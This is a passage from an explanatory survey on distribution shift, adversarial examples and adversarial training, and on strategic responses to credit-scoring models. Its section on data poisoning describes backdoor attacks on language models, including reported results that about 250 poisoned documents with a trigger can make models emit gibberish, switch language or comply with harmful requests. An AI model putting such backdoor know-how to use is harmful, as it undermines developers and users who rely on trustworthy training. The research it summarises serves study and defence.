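Reversals can also arise without a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the target, are enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A flexible model can fit wrong labels in its training data by giving weight to nuisance features, which may do little harm until those features shift. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier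 under these conditions, and find the reversal in synthetic and real data. Larger datasets did not remove it and sometimes made it worse. Developers therefore cannot assume accuracy on the line, but its absence does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

### How often harmful shifts occur

Both sides agree that a model relying on a strong non-causal cue loses accuracy when the cue reverses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with a causal shape feature and a colour that agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. An ordinarily trained model scored about 99% in training and 14% in the test, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% in both. Nastl and Hardt's results don't conflict with this, but the simulation assumes a complete reversal.

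Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend the causal approach more broadly. They argue that causal knowledge eases the conflict between accuracy and robustness by helping a developer keep the stable correlations and drop the rest. They propose judging models by *interventional accuracy*, meaning accuracy after changes to the process that generates the data. They concede that statistical methods may be enough when a developer has a single goal, such as robustness, and expects only limited changes. They consider causal reasoning necessary when a model must also meet other demands, such as fairness or privacy.

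Interventional accuracy depends on which interventions are considered. If they resemble the differences between domains in the 16 tabular tasks, the predictor that uses all the features also has the higher interventional accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that special methods do well when a simple cue shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST or Waterbirds, and help less when many subtle features shift, as in most of DomainBed. Even in their own version of Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beat ERM by only 3 percentage points with 500 training examples and 1 point with 2,000.

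How often harmful shifts occur remains in dispute. Suppose a developer can install either the mark rule or the opacity rule in many new hospitals. In most of them the mark agrees with pneumonia 90% of the time, as in hospital 1, but in a share h of them it agrees only 10% of the time. The mark rule's average accuracy is 90% − 80h percentage points, so it beats the opacity rule's 75% until h reaches about 19%. A developer who cares about average accuracy needs an estimate of h, while one who cannot accept a failure in any hospital should choose the opacity rule if h is above zero. Neither existing benchmarks nor published medical failures provide that estimate, because the benchmarks are not a random sample of the places where people use models, and researchers often investigate a model because something has gone wrong.

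## Altered inputs and poisoned training data

A developer choosing between the mark rule and the opacity rule needs to know how often the mark misleads in practice. That frequency stops mattering when someone can search for inputs that make the model fail, or add misleading examples to its training data.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs while the true label stays the same. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal definition. If f is the classifier and x the original input, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε and

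f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

although a person would still give both inputs the same label. For photographs, ε often limits the change to any single pixel. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values, which is hard to see.

A natural shift does not depend on the model. Hospital 2's ward routine would be the same whatever model hospital 1 had trained. An attacker uses the model, or a similar one, to choose the δ that most increases the error on a given input. People who change their own features to get a more favorable prediction also respond to the model, but they don't have to keep their changes too small to see.

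Researchers therefore report both a model's *clean accuracy*, which is its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its *robust accuracy*, which is the share of cases it still gets right after the worst change within the limit.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to show why an accurate classifier can be easy to attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also many weak features, independent given y. Suppose there are 10,000, each with a mean of 0.02y and a standard deviation of 1.

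A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.02y. Zero is then two standard deviations from the mean, so the average has the wrong sign in only 2.3% of cases. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, the mean becomes −0.02y, and the average has the correct sign in only 2.3% of cases.

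| Rule | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for unaltered inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% |

A change of 0.04 is tiny next to a standard deviation of 1, but it works because all 10,000 changes push the average in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would cancel out and leave the accuracy at 97.7%. Even a natural shift that reversed a tenth of the weak features would lower accuracy only to 94.5%.

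Ordinary training leads a model to rely on the fragile average because training minimises error on unaltered inputs, and the weak features together make fewer errors than the strong one. In a typical case, the weak features multiply the odds on the correct label by about 3,000 (e⁸), while the strong feature multiplies them by 19. The best combination therefore usually follows the weak features when the two disagree. The average would still be the better cue with unlimited data and no preference for simple features.

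Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier can avoid the problem. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time and the attacker can move each feature by 0.04, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%.

The classifier with 99% clean accuracy shows why. It errs on only 1% of all cases, while the strong feature is wrong in 5%, so in at least four fifths of that 5% the classifier must follow the weak features against the strong one. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features in a case where the strong feature is right. The altered case is statistically identical to a case with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier will give it the opposite label at least four fifths of the time. Under attack,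 it therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, which is 19% of all cases.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces the average error with the average of the worst errors that an attacker could cause:

minimise (1/m) · Σ max_δ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)), where the size of δ is at most ε.

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the most damaging change to each training example, then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed examples. In the model with weak features, this produces a linear classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Ordinary training produces a linear classifier that is over 99% accurate without an attack and under 1% accurate with one, if the weak features are at least twice as informative as in the example above.

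Tsipras and colleagues observed something similar in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored any pixel whose correlation was too weak. Adversarial training could raise accuracy on unaltered images when the training set was small, but it lowered that accuracy on the full training sets, for both digits and photographs.

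### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain fragile but informative features like the weak ones in this model. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then define three kinds of feature, using labels of +1 and −1.

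- A *useful* feature correlates with the label, so the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A *robust* feature stays useful under attack. The average of y · f(x + δ) is above zero even when the attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for each input.
- A *useful, non-robust* feature correlates with the label on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

In the example, the strong feature scores 0.90 on unaltered inputs and 0.86 after the worst change of 0.04. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, scores 0.89 before the attack and −0.89 after it. The two are almost equally useful, but only the strong feature is robust.

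These definitions apply to one data distribution and one set of permitted changes, and don't cover causes or whether an association holds in another hospital. A non-robust feature may predict well in every natural domain and be an unstable cue only if we count attacked inputs as a separate domain.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every useful feature was fragile.

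1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal images.
2. They picked a new class for each training image and changed the image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the changed image the label of the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal images with the correct labels.

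One version assigned the new class at random, and the other followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
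| Changed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%. With random labels, the visible content of a picture barely predicts its new label, so the classifier had to learn mainly from the faint patterns that the changes had added. The fixed rule is a harder test because the visible content does predict the new label, and a classifier that relied on it would get nearly every normal image wrong. The scores of 43.7% and 64.4% mean that the classifiers still learned a good deal from the faint patterns, and that the same patterns help to identify normal images.

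This also explains why an attack designed for one model often fools another. Models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks designed for the original classifier.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They had less success reproducing Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on a dataset meant to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust classifier. Their classifier's robust accuracy was 42.2% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training protected much better than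 filtering the data, giving 83.2% and 61.6%.

### Attacks that use no feature of the data

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some successful attacks contain nothing useful for a model to learn. He looked for changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 classifier but not ten others trained the same way, then used them to repeat the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table compares these changes with ordinary ones of the same maximum size.

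| Changes | Fool a newly trained classifier | Accuracy after retraining, correct labels | Accuracy after retraining, labels by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to one classifier | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The model retrained on the specific changes learned from the visible content, so it gave most normal images the wrong label that the rule assigned. The changes had exploited what Nakkiran calls a bug, a quirk of one classifier.

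He also built a task with no fragile features, telling all-black images from all-white ones. A simple rule can still tell them apart after very large changes to the pixels. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a network trained until it fitted almost all of them became so irregular that changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), could flip its answer on nearly every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had begun to fit the wrong labels.

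Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, removing the bugs will not end the vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's changes hardly ever fool other models, as their account predicts for changes without useful features.

To measure how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting weights and checked whether a successful attack also changed the copies' predictions. They call an attack an adversarial bug if it barely affects the copies.

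| Largest change to a pixel | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Share of bugs | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Each share is the fraction of successful attacks whose effect on the copies was less than a tenth of the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. Very small attacks on the ordinary classifier mostly exploited its quirks, while almost all larger ones used features that the copies had also learned. The cut-off is a matter of choice, and Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of attack.

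The two weaknesses may need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours models whose error changes little when their weights change, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to manipulate the features shared with the copies. Adversarial training increased that size about fourfold.

### Whether the fragile features are real

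When an attacker pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat", faint but recognisable traces of cats may get into it, and these may explain part of the accuracy in the relabelling experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points reached with random labels. This explanation is weaker for the fixed rule, where the recognisable content points mostly to the wrong class.

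In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute what counts as a useful feature, arguing that a truly useful one should help under many ways of learning. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from pictures alone: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each, they trained a simple linear classifier on what the method had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy when the same method learned from normal images, and recorded the lowest ratio among the four methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks designed under one learning method also rarely worked on models trained by another.

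They conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to a learning method. The experiment shows that these features are much less useful when models are trained without labels. Preserving a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label does little to help a model fill in a missing patch. But the disagreement is partly about what "useful" should mean, because Ilyas and colleagues made their claim about models trained to predict labels, and for those models the features do help with new, unaltered images.

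### Concepts stored in shared directions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store information. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *activations*, and much research assumes that each concept the network uses corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. In *superposition*, the network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If aᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ its direction, a reading of concept j gives

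aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small on normal inputs because few concepts are active at once. But suppose 100 other directions each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. An attacker who activates each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat". As with the 10,000 weak features, many small changes add up, but these concepts may have nothing to do with cats.

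In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units to test whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. The networks generally became easier to attack when they had to store more features, and training them against attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real image network, so there they tested only whether training against attacks reduces it, using an indirect measure. A tool that breaks activations into separate concepts worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. In an ordinary network, attacked images also activated about 2.8 times as many concepts as normal ones at the last stage measured.

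Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't show how much it contributes in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability, not that it is required. In their small networks, they could calculate the best attack from the stored directions, and attacks found by ordinary search nearly matched it (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). As the directions in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. They found the same kind of structure in larger image classifiers, most of which had an added layer that forced the network to compress its concepts.

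The superposition account is compatible with the one based on fragile features. The relabelling experiment shows that attacks can use patterns that help to classify normal images, and a network may also store those patterns in overlapping directions. But if superposition matters in real networks, choosing better features won't fully solve the problem. A network that used only stable, meaningful concepts could still confuse them under attack if it stored them in overlapping directions.

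### What current defences achieve

Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, preprint, July 2026) collected results for 186 adversarially trained image models published between 2018 and 2024, all tested with the same strong set of attacks. It compared their accuracy on unaltered images with published figures for ordinary models.

| Images and limit on the attack | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy to an ordinary model of the same design |
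|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change (Euclidean length) of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same network design. The gaps reflect differences in training data and methods as well as the effect of robustness, because the ordinary models came from other projects.

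The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked images when alterations were limited to 8/255. The best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. Robust accuracy figures apply only to the attack sizes tested. In the study by Crawford and colleagues, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 14.2% when the limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

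Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the attack changes roughly 10% of them so much that the original label no longer fits. By the definition above, those images are not adversarial examples. The 90% figure is approximate because the human experiment was small. The study also estimates that matching people by making models larger and training them longer would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Scale alone is therefore impractical, though better methods could reduce the computation needed.

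### An attack as an intervention

In causal terms, an attack is an intervention on the input that does not change the target. For example, altering some pixels in a photograph of a dog does not change the dog. The model errs because it learned P(Y | X) from pictures produced entirely by the usual process, and an attacker has now set some of the details. On this reading, adversarial examples resemble shortcuts, since in both cases the model relies on an association that an intervention can break. The worst-case theorem would then seem to be a reason to use causal features.

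However, the theorem assumes that the target responds when an intervention changes a cause, whereas an attacker changes only the record of the cause. In the linear example, the causal predictor uses only exposure (X1), while the least-squares rule, 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, relies mostly on the blood test (X2). Suppose an attacker adds c to one or both records without affecting the patient.

| Records altered | Error, causal predictor | Error, least squares |
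|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 1 | 0.20 + 0.64c² |
| Exposure | 1 + c² | 0.20 + 0.04c² |
| Both | 1 + c² | 0.20 + c² |

The causal predictor performs better only if the attacker can alter the blood test but not the exposure record, and c is more than about 1.12. A causal feature protects against an attack if it is harder to falsify, but a feature is not harder to falsify just because it is a cause.

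Fragile features can also be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features that people use too, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The animal produces these details in every natural setting, so they help a model predict the label. An attacker can still distort them without hiding the animal. Developers who kept only the features with a real connection to the label would therefore keep these fragile ones too.

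A model can therefore resist attacks but fail under natural shift, or the reverse. A scanner mark that covers a corner of an X-ray is robust because changes of 8/255 per pixel cannot erase it, so adversarial training in hospital 1 would not push a model to ignore it. The resulting model would fail in hospital 2, like the mark rule. If the strong feature in the model with 10,000 weak features becomes useless in a new domain, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, while the average of the weak features, though fragile under attack, stays at 97.7%.

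Adversarial training might still help with some natural shifts, because Tsipras and colleagues found that it makes image models more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people would consider important. But it also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. If adversarially trained models follow the same linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new domains that Miller and colleagues found for ordinary models, they will usually be less accurate in new domains too.

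### Planting a cue in the training data

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns an association the attacker has chosen. In a *backdoor* attack, the added examples pair a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker plants the trigger as an unstable cue, which predicts the behaviour perfectly in the training data but has no connection with it elsewhere. Once the model is in use, the attacker supplies the trigger to produce the behaviour. A test on ordinary inputs will not reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

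Poisoning can also exploit fragile features. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could reverse the relabelling experiment to make a classifier confuse the classes in a chosen way. The attacker would change every training image imperceptibly and leave the labels correct. The 43.7% result on CIFAR-10 implies that the classifier would then give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for about that share of normal images.

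Language models learn from public web text, some of which an attacker could write. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption and reports that 250 documents were enough.

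Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers then measured the *perplexity* of the models' text, or how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

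The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but no attack succeeded with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned text in the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. These models still refused most harmful requests without the trigger.

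The percentage of poisoned data may matter so little because clean text, however much is added, contains no evidence against the planted association. More clean data can weaken an ordinary shortcut by supplying counterexamples, such as cows on sand, but a rare trigger never occurs in clean text. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset any dilution by clean text.

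Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The gibberish and language-switching experiments tested simple behaviours, and the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. The results therefore do not establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison a much larger model, or to implant a harmful behaviour that has to survive later safety training.

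Comparing data sources is an unreliable defence against a planted trigger. If the attacker spreads poisoned documents across every source, the trigger predicts the same behaviour in all of them, and the association looks invariant. Developers who knew the trigger could delete the documents that contain it, but an attacker has an incentive to choose one they will not notice.

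## When people and optimisers adapt to the predictor

A bank that scores loan applicants gives them a reason to find out what raises their scores. Unlike the attacker behind an adversarial example, an applicant can make large, visible changes, and some of these change the applicant's actual likelihood of repaying as well as the prediction. Someone who pays off old debts to qualify for a loan also becomes more likely to repay it.

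*Gaming* means changing a feature to get a better prediction without changing the predicted outcome. *Improvement* means changing a cause of the outcome, so the outcome gets better too.

### A lender and twenty rejected applicants

In this invented example, a lender has 80 applicants. It approves 60, of whom 54 repay, and rejects 20, of whom 6 would have repaid. The rejected applicants then learn what the model rewards. If it rewards a cue that doesn't affect repayment, such as a long contact list on their phones, they can get loans by adding contacts, but still only 6 would repay. If it rewards low debts, they have to pay off some of what they owe to get loans, and 17 of the 20 then repay the new loans.

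| Response of the 20 | Loans made | Loans repaid | Share repaid | Correct decisions on all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 54 | 90% | 68 (85%) |
| Gaming | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60 (75%) |
| Improvement | 80 | 71 | 89% | 71 (89%) |

Gaming changes P(repayment | cue), so the lender's own rule has produced a concept shift. Improvement is closer to a covariate shift, because people change a cause of repayment and that cause still works the same way. It isn't a pure covariate shift, since the newcomers repay 85% of the time and the original borrowers 90%. The two groups may differ in something the lender does not record, such as job security.

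Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule f encourages as

I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f − average of Y before.

In the example, before anyone responded to the rule, 60 of the 80 people would have repaid a loan. Gaming leaves that number at 60, so I(f) is 0. Paying off debts raises it to 71, so I(f) is 11/80, or about 0.14. Miller, Milli and Hardt say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many people game it.

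They add that the word "gaming" often reflects the moral judgment of whoever runs the system. The six applicants who would have repaid all along might disagree, since gaming got them loans that the lender had wrongly refused.

### The two-step game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

1. Jury publishes a classifier f.
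2. Contestant, who has features x, sees f and moves to the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change.

Jury wants to classify people correctly after they have moved. Because Jury commits first, it can choose a rule with the response in mind.

Suppose applicants who score 60 or more before any manipulation are good risks, and a loan is worth enough to make people raise their scores by up to 10 points. With a cut-off of 60, everyone who started at 50 or above gets a loan. With a cut-off of 70, only people who started at 60 or above get one, so the lender makes no mistakes. But good applicants who started between 60 and 70 now have to spend effort inflating their scores to get the loan they deserved.

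The solution also depends on everyone facing the same costs. An applicant at 50 who can raise their score by 20 points passes the higher cut-off, while a good applicant at 62 who can add only 5 does not. With many features and arbitrary costs, computing Jury's best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues also show that for a natural class of cost functions, Jury can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff, even when it must learn from labelled examples.

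### Performative prediction and retraining

Strategic classification is a special case of *performative prediction*, in which using a model changes the distribution of the data it is applied to. This can happen without strategic behaviour. If a hospital had used the 1990s pneumonia models to send asthma patients home, more of those patients would probably have died, even if none had tried to influence the prediction. Goodhart's law expresses a similar idea informally, saying that once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The lending example supports the law if the measure is the contact list, but much less if it is the applicant's debts.

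A common response is to retrain the model whenever its accuracy drops. An invented example shows what this can achieve. Before anyone adapts, a feature x equals the target Y exactly, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts b·x, and training sets b = 1. Half of the people cannot change x. For the other half, the best response is to raise it by 2b. The lender can subtract the average effect of this from its predictions, but it doesn't know who adapted, so its mean squared error is

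(1 − b)² + b⁴.

At b = 1, the error is 1, no better than predicting the average for everyone. Retraining on the changed data gives b = 0.5. People then adapt less, so the next round gives 0.8, the one after that 0.61, and the weights settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The model is now *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. But it isn't the best model to use, because b = 0.59 gives an error of 0.29. Retraining doesn't find this lower weight because it treats people's behaviour as fixed, while a lender that commits to a rule can take into account that a lower weight discourages manipulation.

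If the second half instead raise x by 6b, the weight never settles under retraining and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a similar cycle in a simulation with three features. It compares ordinary regression with a *strategy-robust* rule, whose weights are chosen by predicting how people will respond to them.

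| Rule | Weight on the easiest feature to manipulate | Squared error in training | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The retrained rules always performed well on the latest data but failed as soon as people saw them. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to show how much damage manipulation can do, so the size of the errors can't be used to estimate what a typical lender would face.

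### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

A lender might prefer a rule that encourages people to become more creditworthy to one that only stays accurate when they game it. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that any general procedure for designing such improvement-encouraging rules could also be used to discover causes. The procedure would take the joint distribution and the costs of changing each feature, then return a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists. Their running example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Contributions are correlated with skill, perhaps because contributing builds skill or because skilled people contribute more.

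1. Make skill the target, and set the costs so that people can change their contributions for free but cannot afford to change anything else.
2. If contributing builds skill, some change in contributions raises average skill. A rule can reward exactly that change, so the procedure returns a rule.
3. If skill leads people to contribute, no change in contributions affects skill, so the procedure reports failure.
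4. The answer therefore reveals the direction of the arrow. Repeating this for each pair of directly connected variables gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

Observational data generally do not determine those directions, so the procedure needs causal information from another source, such as an experiment or an assumption.

The proof requires that for every arrow V → W, some change to V raises the average of W. Miller, Milli and Hardt show that this condition holds when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, under standard technical conditions. The condition fails if V only makes W more variable. They also say the task is still possible despite the theorem, since people can and do learn about causes. The theorem concerns a procedure that works for any costs, so a company with one hiring rule needs only some of this causal knowledge. It could raise the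 reward for contributions in a few randomly chosen cities and measure whether programmers there become more skilled.

Knowing the direction of causation is not enough to tell whether a rule will encourage improvement or gaming either, because a rule can encourage improvement without using any causal feature. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark, rewarding marks makes people learn. If getting leaked exam papers is easier than studying, the same rule encourages gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt give a mathematical version with the same structure as the earlier linear example, in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together is easy enough compared with changing Z alone, people raise both, and Y rises with X.

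### When a causal classifier makes no mistakes

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when a lender should use only causal features. In their model, some features cause repayment, and others predict it only because a hidden variable affects both them and repayment. They suggest income as a causal feature, education as a non-causal one and socioeconomic background as the hidden variable.

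Their first result gives conditions under which a causal classifier has zero error after people adapt. Suppose a person repays if income plus a hidden bonus from their background, either 0 or 20, is at least 50. People with incomes below 30 never repay, those at 50 or above always do, and those in between repay only if they have the bonus. The lender approves incomes of 50 or more. If everyone is willing and able to raise their income by up to 20 to get a loan, everyone in the middle group reaches 50 and repays. Those who started below 30 can't reach the cut-off and wouldn't have repaid. The lender therefore makes no mistakes, and this remains true if people become willing to raise their incomes further.

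The general theorem requires the same conditions as the example. The causal features and the hidden variable must fully determine the outcome. Moving the causal features in a certain direction must never make the outcome worse, whatever the hidden variable's value. Everyone whose outcome is ambiguous must be able to reach, with limited effort, a region where the outcome is certainly good, and people must be willing to make that effort. In the example, if applicants were willing to raise their incomes by only 10, the lender would reject people with incomes between 30 and 40 who have the bonus and would have repaid.

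When outcomes are partly random, zero error is out of reach. For a model trained on data from before people adapted, Góis and colleagues divide the expected loss afterwards into three parts:

loss = incomplete-information error + transfer error + unavoidable uncertainty.

The first part of the loss comes from features that don't reveal the hidden variable. The second, the transfer error, comes from using a model fitted to the old data instead of the best one for the new data. A causal classifier may have a larger first part because it ignores clues to the hidden variable, but its transfer error is zero, and its total loss has a fixed upper limit. A classifier that uses all the features has no such limit, because people can change the non-causal features in ways that make its predictions arbitrarily bad. Like the worst-case theorem, this result describes what could happen. A classifier that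 uses all the features may still do better if people adapt only a little.

Zero transfer error also requires that the hidden variable not affect the causal features. This is doubtful in the loan example, because people's backgrounds probably influence their incomes. If so, a given income would mean something different once people from other backgrounds had worked their way up to it.

Góis and colleagues also study whether people gain when a lender begins to anticipate their responses. In the short term they lose, because the lender sets a higher bar and approves fewer of them. Over a longer period, a person who gets a loan and defaults may lose a home. Let an approval be worth δ. People as a group gain from the stricter rule only if the cost of a failed loan to the borrower exceeds

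(extra effort + δ × approvals lost) / (people who switch from gaming to improvement + defaulters now rejected).

Suppose that an approval is worth 1 and the stricter rule requires extra effort equivalent to a loss of 3. The rule leads 15 people to improve when they would otherwise have gamed, and it rejects 5 who would have defaulted and 2 who would have repaid. The threshold is then (3 + 7)/20 = 0.5, so people gain on average if a failed loan costs the borrower more than half of what an approval is worth. The two who would have repaid are still worse off.

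The main experiments use simulated people with one causal and one non-causal feature. As the simulated people became willing to do more to adapt, the best rule put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. An appendix adds a version with real data for the observed feature, but people's responses are still simulated. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they can't show whether real borrowers behave this way.

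### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested how real people respond. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that set credit limits from calls, texts and other behaviour. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 aspects of phone use. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

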